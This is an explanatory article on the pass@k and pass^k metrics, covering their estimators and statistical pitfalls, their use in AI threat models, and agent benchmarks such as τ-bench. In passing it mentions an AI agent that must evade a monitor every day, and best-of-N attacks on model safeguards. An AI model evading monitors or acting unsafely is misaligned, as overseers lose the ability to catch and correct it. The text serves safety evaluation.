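# Pass@k, pass^k and the choice of success metric for AI threat models

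## Repeated attempts and threat models

Pass@k and pass^k are two ways of scoring an AI model that makes several attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a model succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, its pass@3 is about 98% and its pass^3 is about 42%.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The difference matters in AI safety because developers and governments use test scores to judge whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. Pass@k describes the situation of an attacker who can retry in private until something works, while pass^k is much closer to that of an AI agent that has to evade the same monitor every day for a month.

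### Terms

A task is one test item with fixed inputs and a fixed criterion of success, such as software with a known bug and automatic checks that a correct repair will pass. A trial, or attempt, is one fresh run at a task. These definitions follow *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for teams that build such tests, which also uses the 75% example. Many tests that matter for safety involve agents. An agent is a model inside a software loop, called a scaffold, that lets it call tools, read the results and act again, so a test of an agent measures the model and the scaffold together.

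The per-task success rate, *p*, is the chance that a single trial of a given task succeeds. It varies by task, so a model might have a rate of 90% on one and 50% on another. Averaging *p* over all the tasks in a benchmark gives pass@1, the score given in most published results.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* trials of a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all *k* trials succeed, also averaged over tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, proposed pass^k as a companion to the older pass@k. When *k* is 1, both metrics equal pass@1. As *k* grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level.

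If trials on a task are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* trials succeed with probability *p*^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^k. The corresponding figure for a benchmark is the average of these probabilities across its tasks. Putting the benchmark's average score into either formula instead gives the wrong answer unless every task has the same success rate.

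### Why the same model passes and then fails

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software called the decoder usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give a toy example in which a customer-support agent has a 64% chance of looking up the order, a 20% chance of escalating the case, a 14% chance of asking a clarifying question and a 2% chance of denying the request. The agent therefore does something other than its most likely move in 36% of runs. The result of each action is added to the text from which the agent chooses its next one, so two runs that differ by a single token can have different outcomes.

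The temperature setting partly determines how often the agent chooses something other than its most likely move. Halving the temperature in the same toy case raises the agent's probability of looking up the order to 87%. At a temperature of zero, the decoder always picks the most likely token.

Variation also comes from outside the model. In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer. Yao and colleagues keep the customer's instructions and the database's behaviour the same across trials, and rely on sampling from both models to produce different conversations. The choice of customer model also affects the agent's score. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family and used seven different models as the customer. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. Each pairing ran only once per task, so some of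 that spread is chance, but the agent was the same throughout. Outside the laboratory, results can also vary because web pages change, databases update and external services time out.

Setting the temperature to zero does not get rid of all this, or even make the model's own output fully repeatable. Computers round off when they add, so the order of the additions can alter the last digit of a sum. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one ranks first. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) describes the cause as numerical, with no random draw involved. The company Thinking Machines Lab, in a post that Willison (2025) quoted, named varying server load, and the varying batch size that comes with it, as the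 main reason nearly all hosted models give inconsistent answers. Numerical precision and hardware also matter, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), and users often cannot control the hardware.

The size of the combined effect is known for at least one kind of work. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three openly available models in two scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. They repeated every configuration ten times at each of two temperature settings, for 60,000 runs in total. The best and worst benchmark scores from ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Temperature zero did not narrow the spread for any of the six pairings of model and scaffold. One model, Qwen3-32B, solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the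 tasks at that setting. Results on individual tasks vary more than the total score shows, because a new success on one task can offset a new failure on another.

The same experiment shows that choosing temperature zero for tidier results can understate a model's success rate. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for programming, solved 31.4% of tasks in the simpler scaffold at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. Devstral-2 showed no significant difference. A success rate therefore applies to a model in a particular set-up, and an attacker can choose a better set-up than the tester did.

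### Four facts about a threat model

A threat model describes who or what causes harm, by what steps, with what resources and under what constraints. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (Gekker, Segal et al., 2025) recommends settling the threat model before designing the test. Its procedure starts with a decision, such as whether to release a model. The evaluator then identifies the threat models relevant to that decision, then the abilities that would make a critical difference to an attacker, and finally sets a threshold above which an ability counts as dangerous.

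Gekker and colleagues work through an example in which software developers employed at critical infrastructure use an AI system to attack it from within. Because these developers already know the target, help with scouting it from outside adds little, but help with moving from one machine to the next inside the network adds a lot. For illustration, Gekker and colleagues set the threshold at code that makes this movement possible and causes damage 10% of the time.

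How much a 10% success rate matters depends on what happens after a failure. If security staff catch the developer after the first failure, the overall chance of success is 10%. If the developer can make 20 independent attempts unnoticed, the chance of at least one success is about 88%. Both scenarios are invented to show the arithmetic. Gekker and colleagues treat the number of runs as a matter for the wider risk assessment, not the design of any single test, though they suggest that testers may cap the number of attempts to imitate the limits on real attackers. Whether a model that succeeds at 5% of tasks is dangerous is, in their words, "a threat-model specific question".

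Four facts about the threat model settle most of that question. The first is how many attempts the attacker gets. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) separates environments that an attacker can reset from those that retain the effects of earlier attempts. An attacker taking apart a program on their own computer can restore the original file and start again as often as they like, but one guessing passwords at a login page may find the account locked after a few failures. The paper sets *k* to 1 for environments that retain these effects. This is a simplification, since many lockout policies allow three or five tries, but it correctly treats the limit as imposed by the target, regardless of the model's skill.

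The choice of metric also depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Sometimes the attacker loses only the money spent on computing time. *When Success Rates Mislead*, from the security-testing company Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs, where Gekker and colleagues worked), gives the example of an attack that works in 1% of runs at $1 a run. The attacker can expect to spend $100 on average before succeeding, which many criminals can afford. The same analysis also describes skilled groups, often backed by a state, that target one specific live system. In these operations, a failure can alert the defenders, set off legal or political consequences, or close that route for good. Serious consequences affect the choice of metric in much the same way as a limit on attempts, but the two are separate, because an attacker who is able to try again may still not dare to.

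Retrying is also of little use to somebody who has no checker, meaning a way to tell which attempt worked. Computer security problems often have one built in, since an attacker can see whether they got into the system or whether the deciphered text is readable. Wei and colleagues regard this as one reason offensive hacking suits repeated sampling so well. Without a checker, somebody who picks at random from a hundred answers is as likely to succeed as somebody who asked once, so the relevant figure is pass@1 however large *k* is. A weak checker that rejects some of the bad answers puts the success rate between pass@1 and pass@k.

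Harm may follow from a single success, or it may require success every time. A thief who copies a customer database needs only one working intrusion, and earlier failures don't matter once the data is out. A hidden agent that has to pass inspection every day fails if it lapses once. Pass@k fits the thief, and pass^k fits the hidden agent. Anthropic similarly advises product developers to use pass@k for tools where one good result is enough and pass^k for agents that people need to be consistent. A safeguard that has to withstand all *k* attempts holds only if every attack fails, so its pass^k is one minus the attack's pass@k.

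These facts can favour different metrics at different stages of one attack. Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who gets only one attempt at a live system but can first improve the agent elsewhere. The attacker gathers information about the target, builds a copy of its behaviour and trains the agent on the copy, where failures are private and have no penalty. Retries matter a great deal during this preparation, but against the real target the attacker has a single attempt, whose chance of success depends on the preparation. A threat model that treats the whole operation as one stage will describe only one of these stages correctly.

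### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The threat models so far involve someone who wants the model to succeed. Other tests look at what a model does unasked, or whether it chooses a harmful course when a harmless one is available. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes capabilities from propensities. A model has a capability if it would usually succeed at something when it tried, and a propensity if it tends to do that thing. For example, a model may be able to teach someone to make a biological weapon but still refrain from doing so.

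*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) observes that capability tests have had most of the attention. Their results can't replace tests of propensity, which measure what a model tends to do. *PropensityBench* (2025), which examines what models would do if they had dangerous tools, reports that a model's general ability is largely independent of its tendency to act unsafely under pressure. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now calls for developers to examine both capabilities and propensities, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

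The word "usually" in the definition of capability does not suit cases where an attacker can try repeatedly. A model that completes an attack in 1% of runs does not usually succeed, but someone with a checker and a modest budget can still get a working attack from it. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats the gap between pass@1 and pass@k as a sign of solutions that a model can produce but does not produce consistently. This looser sense of "can" is the relevant one for misuse by a patient attacker, but it would be a poor guide to whether a business should rely on the same model for the same work.

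In a test of tendency, "success" means that the unwanted behaviour occurred, and usually nobody is retrying to bring it about. The number *k* then stands for the occasions on which the behaviour could arise in ordinary use. A model that does something harmful once in 1,000 conversations has a 63% chance of doing it at least once in the next 1,000, if the conversations are independent and equally likely to provoke it. A popular model has 1,000 conversations very quickly. However, the calculation needs an accurate rate, and the rate measured in a test that deliberately pressures the model may be far from the rate in everyday conversations.

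## Pass@k, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds

Pass@k comes from research on programs that write code, where checking every attempt by computer takes almost no effort. An attacker's situation may be quite different, so it helps to know which of the metric's assumptions come from that setting.

### From pseudocode to Codex

*SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that turned line-by-line descriptions in plain English into working C++ programs. The system listed possible translations of each line and tried combinations of them, starting with the most probable. Each trial allowed one call to the compiler and one run on public test cases. The system then had to submit a single program, which counted as a success only if it also passed hidden tests. The paper's score, "success rate at B", is the share of programs that the system got right within B trials. The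 best method reached 44.7% with 100 trials. The most probable translation alone reached 25.6% according to the paper's abstract and 24.6% according to its introduction.

These trials were an ordered search, so each one depended on those before it. Many programs contained a line for which the list held no correct translation, so Kulal and colleagues estimated that even an unlimited budget could not raise the score above 55.2% on one of their two test sets or 71.4% on the other. A follow-up, *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020), also measured the fraction of problems solved within a budget of attempts.

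The name pass@k, which *SPoC* does not use, appears in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues credited the metric to Kulal and colleagues but applied it to independent samples from a language model. Their benchmark, HumanEval, had 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 automatic tests each. The largest version of Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 70.2% according to the abstract, or 72.3% according to the results table.

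These scores no longer reflect what models can do, but the reason for the gap still applies. Chen and colleagues show three of the problems, which a single sample solves with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Over 100 independent attempts, success on the first two is almost certain, and the chance of solving the third rises from 0.5% to about 39%. Problems like the third therefore add almost nothing to pass@1 but substantially raise pass@100.

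The best settings also change with *k*. For a mid-sized version of Codex, pass@1 was highest at a temperature of 0.2 and pass@100 at 0.8. Higher temperatures make the samples more varied, which helps pass@k because only one sample has to work. A tester who tunes a model for pass@1 and then calculates pass@100 at the same settings may understate what an attacker could achieve by tuning for pass@100.

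### Estimating the metric

Chen and colleagues point out that measuring pass@100 by running each task 100 times and recording whether any trial succeeded can give very variable results. They instead ran 200 trials per task for values of *k* up to 100 and used all of them in the estimate.

Suppose a tester runs *n* trials of a task and *c* of them succeed. Now pick *k* of the *n* trials at random, without picking any trial twice. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to do this, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of different sets of *k* items that *n* items can form. A set contains no success only if all *k* of its members come from the *n* − *c* failures, and there are C(*n* − *c*, *k*) such sets. Dividing gives the share of sets with no success, and subtracting that share from one gives the estimate:

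pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

If fewer than *k* trials failed, every set must include a success and the estimate is 100%. The tester calculates this figure for each task and then averages over the tasks. (The matching estimator for pass^k counts the sets made up entirely of successes.)

For example, if two of ten trials succeed and *k* is 5, there are 252 possible sets of five trials, and 56 of them (22.2%) contain neither success. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 77.8%.

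A simpler but less accurate method is to put the measured success rate, *c*/*n*, into the formula for independent trials, 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)^*k*. With the same ten trials, this gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 67.2%, which is more than ten percentage points lower.

The shortcut is biased low because it amounts to drawing five of the ten results and putting each one back before the next draw. The same failure can be drawn twice, so the five draws may cover fewer than five separate trials and have fewer chances to include a success.

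The bias also follows from the shape of the formula. Errors in the measured rate do not cancel, because measuring it too low raises the calculated chance of total failure by more than measuring it too high by the same amount reduces it. For a task with a true success rate of 10%, the true pass@10 is 65%, but if many testers each ran ten trials and used the shortcut, their answers would average about 49%.

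Chen and colleagues found that some gap remains even when *n* is more than five times *k*. They also note that the shortcut can make results look better simply because the tester ran more samples. Two laboratories could therefore report different scores for the same model, and both scores would tend to understate what a persistent attacker could do.

The counting formula avoids this bias. Any *k* of the *n* independent trials all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The formula gives the fraction of all *k*-trial subsets that contain at least one success, so its expected value is the true pass@k whenever *n* is at least *k*.

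An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. When *n* equals *k*, the trials contain only one set of *k* attempts, so the estimate for a single task is either 0 or 100%. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) derives the variance for this case. For a task with a 1% success rate and 100 trials, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 48 percentage points for the pass@100 estimate, compared with one point for the pass@1 estimate. Averaging over many tasks reduces the noise in the benchmark score, but that doesn't help when a threat model depends on one particular task.

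### What the number assumes

Pass@k applies to an attacker whose attempts resemble the tester's trials, each starting afresh with the same chance of success, an assumption Kazdan and colleagues state explicitly. This excludes cases where a model reflects on its last failure or repairs its code after reading an error message, and cases where a user adapts each request to the previous refusal. An attacker who learns from failures may succeed more often than pass@k predicts, while attempts that share a cause of failure are less likely to include a success than the same number of independent ones.

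Testers can also mistake unit tests for trials. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes implementations that run an agent once, then enter the number of unit tests as *n* and the number passed as *c*. An agent that passes four of ten unit tests in its only run then gets a pass@5 of 97.6%, and one that passes two of five gets 100%, though neither has completed the task. In a synthetic benchmark, this mistake produced scores of 0.96 to 0.98 where the correct calculation gave between 0 and 0.13. Because the data are synthetic, they indicate how large the error can be but give little evidence of how many benchmarks contain it.

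Jiang and colleagues call the corrected score "reliability@k", a name that can mislead readers in a different way. They say it is meant to measure the chance that a single deliberate attempt succeeds, but the formula still gives the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. An agent that completes a task in three of eight runs would have a reliability@5 of 98%. A business that wants to know how likely one run is to succeed needs pass@1.

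Trials must also start from the same environment. Jiang and colleagues note that one agent run can involve dozens of tool calls and leave changes behind, which the tester has to undo before the next run. Otherwise, the runs are no longer repeated attempts at the same task. A half-finished solution left on the disk would make the next run easier, while deleting a file that the solution needs would make it harder.

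The calculation also doesn't penalize failures, so one success and 99 failures count the same as 100 successes. The choice of *k* therefore has to account for the limits on retrying described in the previous section.

### Finding the success

The other large assumption behind pass@k is that a checker can identify a successful attempt. Chen and colleagues say that pass@k can be read as the success rate when an oracle that already knows the tests picks the best of *k* samples. They compared results with and without that oracle for Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on correct, self-contained functions. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with a single sample, and 77.5% with 100 samples per problem and the unit tests to choose among them. When they instead chose the sample to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%, so most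 of the benefit of the extra samples depended on having the tests.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "coverage", the fraction of problems that at least one sample solves, from "precision", the ability to identify the correct samples. Coverage is the same as pass@k. In software, it can be possible to have both. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an openly available model, solved 15.9% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite in one attempt and 56% in 250, and the projects' own tests could identify the working repairs.

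Results differed on school competition mathematics, where Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per problem from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. They then selected an answer by majority vote or with a reward model, a second model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the largest gain from either method in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Nearly every problem had a correct answer among its 10,000 samples, but these methods failed to select it for more than half of the problems.

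Picking one answer at random leaves the success rate at pass@1, as the previous section explained, but a majority vote may do better or worse. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the vote's accuracy approaches a limit as the number of samples grows, and that this limit depends only on how often the model produces each answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 30% of samples and one particular wrong answer in 45%. Its pass@20 is 99.9%, yet a vote over a very large number of samples will almost always choose the wrong answer. If the right answer still appears in 30% of samples but no wrong answer appears in more than 10%, the same vote will almost always be correct. Pass@1 and pass@k are the same in both cases because they depend only on how often the model is right, not on how its wrong answers are distributed.

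Voting also works only when correct answers can match, as when two correct solutions to an equation give the same number. Two working computer programs or two plans for a laboratory procedure will rarely be identical, so an attacker with no checker cannot simply count votes for many of the outputs that worry people most.

An imperfect checker can capture most of the gain available from repeated sampling. Chen and colleagues also tested Codex on APPS, a set of programming problems whose descriptions each include three worked examples. They drew 1,000 samples per problem and kept only the programs that passed all three examples, wherever any did. Picking one program per problem from the filtered set solved 22.8% of the introductory problems, compared with 4.1% for a single unfiltered sample. A perfect choice among all 1,000 would have solved 25.0%.

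*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) observes that a weak checker's wrong rejections matter less than its wrong acceptances, because one can keep sampling until a good answer gets through. Extra samples don't separate the good answers that pass from the bad ones that pass with them. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are correct, and the checker accepts all of those along with 5% of the incorrect ones. About 17% of the accepted answers are then correct. An attacker who acts on the first accepted answer therefore has at most about a 17% chance of success, even with enough samples for pass@k to approach 100%. That limit rises if the attacker can safely try several accepted answers in the real world, because each try serves as a further check.

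Grading errors also affect the tester. Suppose an automated grader wrongly marks 1% of failures as successes. On a task the model cannot do, this adds one percentage point to pass@1. Over 100 trials, the grader has a 63% chance of recording at least one false success, in which case pass@100 counts the task as solved. A larger *k* therefore requires more accurate grading. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) recommends remeasuring a checker's error rate whenever the model that produces the answers changes, and warns against assuming that a majority vote among automated judges will converge on the truth.

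### When the tester sees no success

An attacker with a script may make thousands of attempts, whereas the tester may have run ten or a hundred. The counting formula can't estimate pass@k for that many attempts, because it needs at least *k* trials.

The problem is most acute when every trial fails. If a model fails a task 100 times in a row, its measured success rate is zero, and so is every estimate of pass@k up to *k* = 100. But a model with a small, non-zero success rate could easily produce the same record. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of *p* at which 100 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05 gives a *p* of just under 3%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation to this bound.

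A model at that bound would have a 5% chance of failing 100 trials in a row, and so a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 100. So even if a model fails every trial in a test of 100, an attacker with 100 attempts may still be likely to succeed.

The table extends the calculation to an attacker with 1,000 attempts. All of its figures are arithmetic.

| Trials run, all failures | 95% upper bound on *p* | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, at that bound |
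|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 3.0% |

To bring the last column down to 5%, the tester needs about 58 failures for every attempt the attacker can make, or about 58,000 for an attacker with 1,000 attempts. That may be feasible for short text answers, but hardly for agent runs that take hours each.

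The bound is a worst case consistent with the data. It is not a best guess, because a model with no chance of doing the task would produce the same 100 failures. Other evidence, such as failure on much easier versions of the task, may make the worst case implausible, but the trials alone cannot.

Testing more tasks lowers the upper bound on a model's average success rate without lowering the bound for any single task. Suppose a model fails 100 trials on each of 50 tasks. Those 5,000 failures put an upper bound of about 0.06% on its average success rate over the benchmark. The model could still have that average by succeeding 3% of the time on one task and never on the others, and an attacker who can choose between targets will look for that task.

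### Extrapolating to large k

When a model succeeds on at least some trials, statisticians can use the spread of success rates across tasks to get a better estimate than a worst-case bound. Kazdan and colleagues stress that pass@k at large *k* depends almost entirely on how many tasks have success rates close to zero, and how close. Tasks with success rates of 25% and 75% are both practically certain to be solved at least once in 1,000 attempts, so the difference between them hardly matters.

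One common approach ignores this spread and fits a curve to the benchmark score. Brown and colleagues found that the logarithm of coverage often follows a power law in the number of samples, though some combinations of model and benchmark deviated noticeably. Kazdan and colleagues criticise a related method, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of *k*. The fitted points all come from the same trials, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The pattern at small *k* may also not hold at larger *k*. In their tests, this method often predicted success rates above 100%.

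Their alternative assumes that the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters. The method selects the parameters that make the observed counts of successes and failures most likely, then averages 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* over the resulting curve. It treats a task with no successes in 20 trials as one of the harder tasks, with a range of possible rates that the other results help to determine, rather than giving it a rate of zero.

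Kazdan and colleagues also changed how the tester allocates trials across tasks. Each new trial goes to the task with the fewest successes so far, with ties going to the task with the fewest attempts. Easy tasks soon stop receiving trials, so most trials go to the harder tasks that determine pass@k at large *k*.

They tested the predictions on existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in programming, mathematics and resistance to harmful requests, with three to six models for each set. They used much smaller samples to forecast pass@k for *k* from 10 to 1,000, then compared the forecasts with the full records. Their method's forecasts were the most accurate across the models and data sets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives'. An older method that also fits a beta distribution, but first sorts the measured rates into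 bins, consistently underestimated pass@k at large *k*.

They give exact errors for an artificial example with 64 tasks, 256 trials in total and a *k* of 1,000. The mean squared error was 0.000006 for their full method and 0.030204 for the older one with its trials spread evenly, which correspond to typical errors of about 0.2 and 17 percentage points. The example favors the new method because the success rates came from a uniform distribution, which is a beta distribution, so the method's assumption was exactly true.

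The assumption can also fail in a way that matters for safety. In another artificial example, half the tasks had a success rate of 30% and the other half were impossible, so pass@k could not exceed 50% however large *k* became. When trials were spread evenly over the tasks, the method could not distinguish impossible tasks from very hard ones, so its forecast was too high. Running more trials on the hard tasks largely fixed this. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that, even with unlimited data, the forecast may not equal the true pass@k if a beta distribution does not fit the benchmark. Their data also cannot measure success rates below about one in 10,000, while developers with very large numbers of users need forecasts for a *k* several orders of magnitude above 10,000.

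In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the same statistical idea to attacks on a model's safeguards. They used 159 harmful requests and tested twelve combinations of model, attack and judge, drawn from two models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini), three types of attack and two automated judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests on which an attack would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

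Their preferred formula takes the share of requests for which all *n* attempts so far have failed and multiplies it by (*n*/*N*)^α to predict the share for which all *N* attempts will fail. Here α is one of the two parameters of the fitted beta distribution. Suppose 100 attempts have all failed for 40% of requests, and α is 0.4. Going to 1,000 attempts multiplies the 40% by about 0.4, leaving 16%, so the attack success rate would rise from 60% to 84%.

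Over the twelve combinations, the predictions missed the true figure by an average of 1.66 percentage points, according to the paper's table of results (its introduction gives 1.25). The plug-in shortcut missed by an average of 12.04 points and never overestimated. In one case it predicted 65.4% when the true figure was 88.0%. The better method also underestimated the true figure in nine of the twelve combinations, and its largest miss was six points. Underestimates are more worrying than overestimates in a safety test because they make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

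The results also show that attacks may rank differently after many attempts than after one. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for the other. A developer who compared the two only on single attempts would have given priority to the attack that is less effective over many attempts.

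The figures also depend on the judge. Another attack-and-model pairing scored 97.6% after 1,000 attempts with one judge and 88.0% with the other, a difference several times larger than the method's average error. Because Feng and colleagues treat the judge as part of each attempt, its occasional false positives accumulate just as real successes do. The extrapolation may therefore predict the judged success rate very accurately and still overstate how often an attacker gets something harmful.

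Feng and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of ten in this test, on two fairly small models, and they caution that the fitted parameters are specific to the requests, attack, model and judge used. In all twelve combinations, the attack had also succeeded on many requests within the first 100 attempts, so the fit had many successes to draw on. If a model fails every trial of every task, the best-fitting beta distribution puts all the success rates at zero, and the forecast is zero for any *k*. The tester must then rely on the upper bound of three divided by the number of trials.

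## Pass^k, tau-bench and other measures of consistency

Pass^k comes from customer service, where a good answer on the fourth attempt doesn't help a customer who got a bad one on the first. Yao and colleagues at the company Sierra designed τ-bench to test agents that talk to customers and change a company's records.

### One task from start to finish

τ-bench has two imaginary businesses, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. The shop's databases hold 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent cannot open them directly and has to use software tools, seven of which change the records and eight of which do not. It also has to follow a written policy. One of the shop's rules is that a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once.

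In one task, GPT-4 plays a customer called Mei Davis, following an instruction that the agent never sees. She wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these things, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and very brief.

The agent has to get this information from her in conversation. It identifies her, looks up the order, and works out from the policy that she must choose between the return and the exchange. The return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. The agent should tell her both figures, get her agreement, and call the return tool with the right order number, item number and payment method. It has at most 30 actions, counting messages and tool calls.

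A program then compares the final database with the only correct one and searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". The agent passes only if both checks succeed. The wording of the conversation and the order in which the agent looks things up don't affect the grade.

This kind of grading works only if each task has exactly one right outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo on each draft task and rewrote the customer's instruction until they saw no remaining ambiguity. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times and re-examined those with few or no successes.

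### Why customer service needed another metric

A programmer can use unit tests to pick out the one good attempt, but a customer-service agent's first attempt may already have refunded the wrong item. Yao and colleagues left out agents that reflect on a failure and try again, because a real agent gets one chance to serve the customer.

The average success rate doesn't show how consistent an agent is. An agent that averages 60% might handle 60% of requests correctly every time and the rest never, or it might have a 60% chance of success on every request. A business could route the difficult requests to human staff in the first case, but in the second it couldn't predict which requests would fail. Pass^k is 60% for the first agent at any *k*, but falls quickly for the second as *k* grows.

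The estimator uses the same counting method as the one for pass@k. With *c* successes in *n* trials of a task, it is the share of all possible sets of *k* trials that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Like the pass@k formula, the pass^k formula is unbiased, but its estimate for a single task can still be far from the truth. Suppose an agent succeeds in eight trials out of ten and the tester wants pass^8. Ten trials contain 45 different sets of eight, and only one contains no failures, so the estimate is 2.2%. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, its true pass^8 is 0.8^8, or 16.8%. The table shows the calculated distribution of results if many testers each ran ten trials with this agent.

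| Successes in ten trials | How often testers would see this | Estimate of pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% |

The estimates average 16.8%, as they should, but only a tester who sees nine successes gets an estimate close to that. The standard deviation is 30 percentage points. Running 100 trials would reduce it to about seven. Averaging over 115 tasks like this one, with ten trials of each, would give the benchmark score a standard deviation of about three points.

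Raising the measured success rate to the power *k* gives a less erratic estimate, but one that is too high on average. In the same example, this shortcut would average 28.7%. The equivalent shortcut for pass@k is too low on average, so a tester who used both would overstate the model's consistency and understate the value of retries.

A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it appears. An agent that succeeds in all ten trials has an estimated pass^10 of 100%. But an agent with a true success rate of 74%, and therefore a true pass^10 of about 5%, would also succeed in all ten about 5% of the time.

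### Scores in 2024 and since

The best agent in the original tau-bench experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o and succeeded on 61.2% of retail trials and 35.2% of airline trials. Its retail pass^8, the probability of succeeding in all eight trials of a task, averaged across tasks, was below 25%. The agent ran at a temperature of zero and the simulated customer at 1.0, so much of the variation probably came from differences in what the customer wrote.

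Yao and colleagues also read one trial of each shop task. GPT-4o failed 40 of the 115, four of them because of mistakes in the customer's instruction. In just over half of the other 36, the agent gave a tool the wrong details or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In a quarter, it made the wrong decision under the policy. For example, one customer wanted to exchange two items, and the policy required the agent to collect every item before using the exchange tool, which works only once per order. The agent exchanged the first item alone and could then do nothing about the second. In most of the remaining failures, the agent completed only some parts of a request.

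These scores are now a historical baseline. They also understate GPT-4o's ability on the airline tasks, because many of those tasks were faulty. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks in 2025, and it uses only the other 26. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for this cleaned set lists answer keys with the wrong passenger details, answer keys that required cancellations the policy prohibited, ambiguous task descriptions, and requests involving dates that had already passed. An agent that correctly follows the policy on a task with a wrong key will fail every time, which lowers both pass@1 and pass^k.

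Thirteen agents in Princeton's table average between 32.1% and 83.1% success on the 26 cleaned tasks. The table seems to predate the final version of the study by Rabanser and colleagues, which added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two newer Gemini models. Jain and Sandhu tested GPT-5.5 on the wider family of τ-bench tasks, as described earlier, but they ran each task only once, so their scores cannot be used to calculate pass^k.

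τ²-bench, the successor to tau-bench, tests how an agent and a customer coordinate when each controls part of the system. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same arrangement. In its version, the agent may control the account records while the customer controls a device that the agent can't reach, so the agent has to explain a step, wait for the customer to take it, and check that it worked. Either the agent or the customer can cause a failure, so it is harder to attribute a low pass^k to the agent alone.

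### What repeating one task leaves out

Pass^k describes repeated attempts at the same task, so it doesn't give the chance that an agent will serve *k* different customers well. Suppose half of a shop's customers want returns, which the agent always handles correctly, and half want exchanges, which it always gets wrong. Its pass^8 is 50%, because half of the tasks succeed every time. The chance that it serves eight randomly chosen customers well is 0.5^8, or about 0.4%.

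Even customers with the same request differ in ways that τ-bench mostly holds fixed. Its simulated customer improvises the wording, but each task has one character with one set of preferences. Agarwal and colleagues at PayPal gave simulated customers different personalities. On one customer-support task, the success rate was 50% with some personalities and 100% with others. The experiment had only 19 conversations over five tasks, so the size of that difference is very uncertain.

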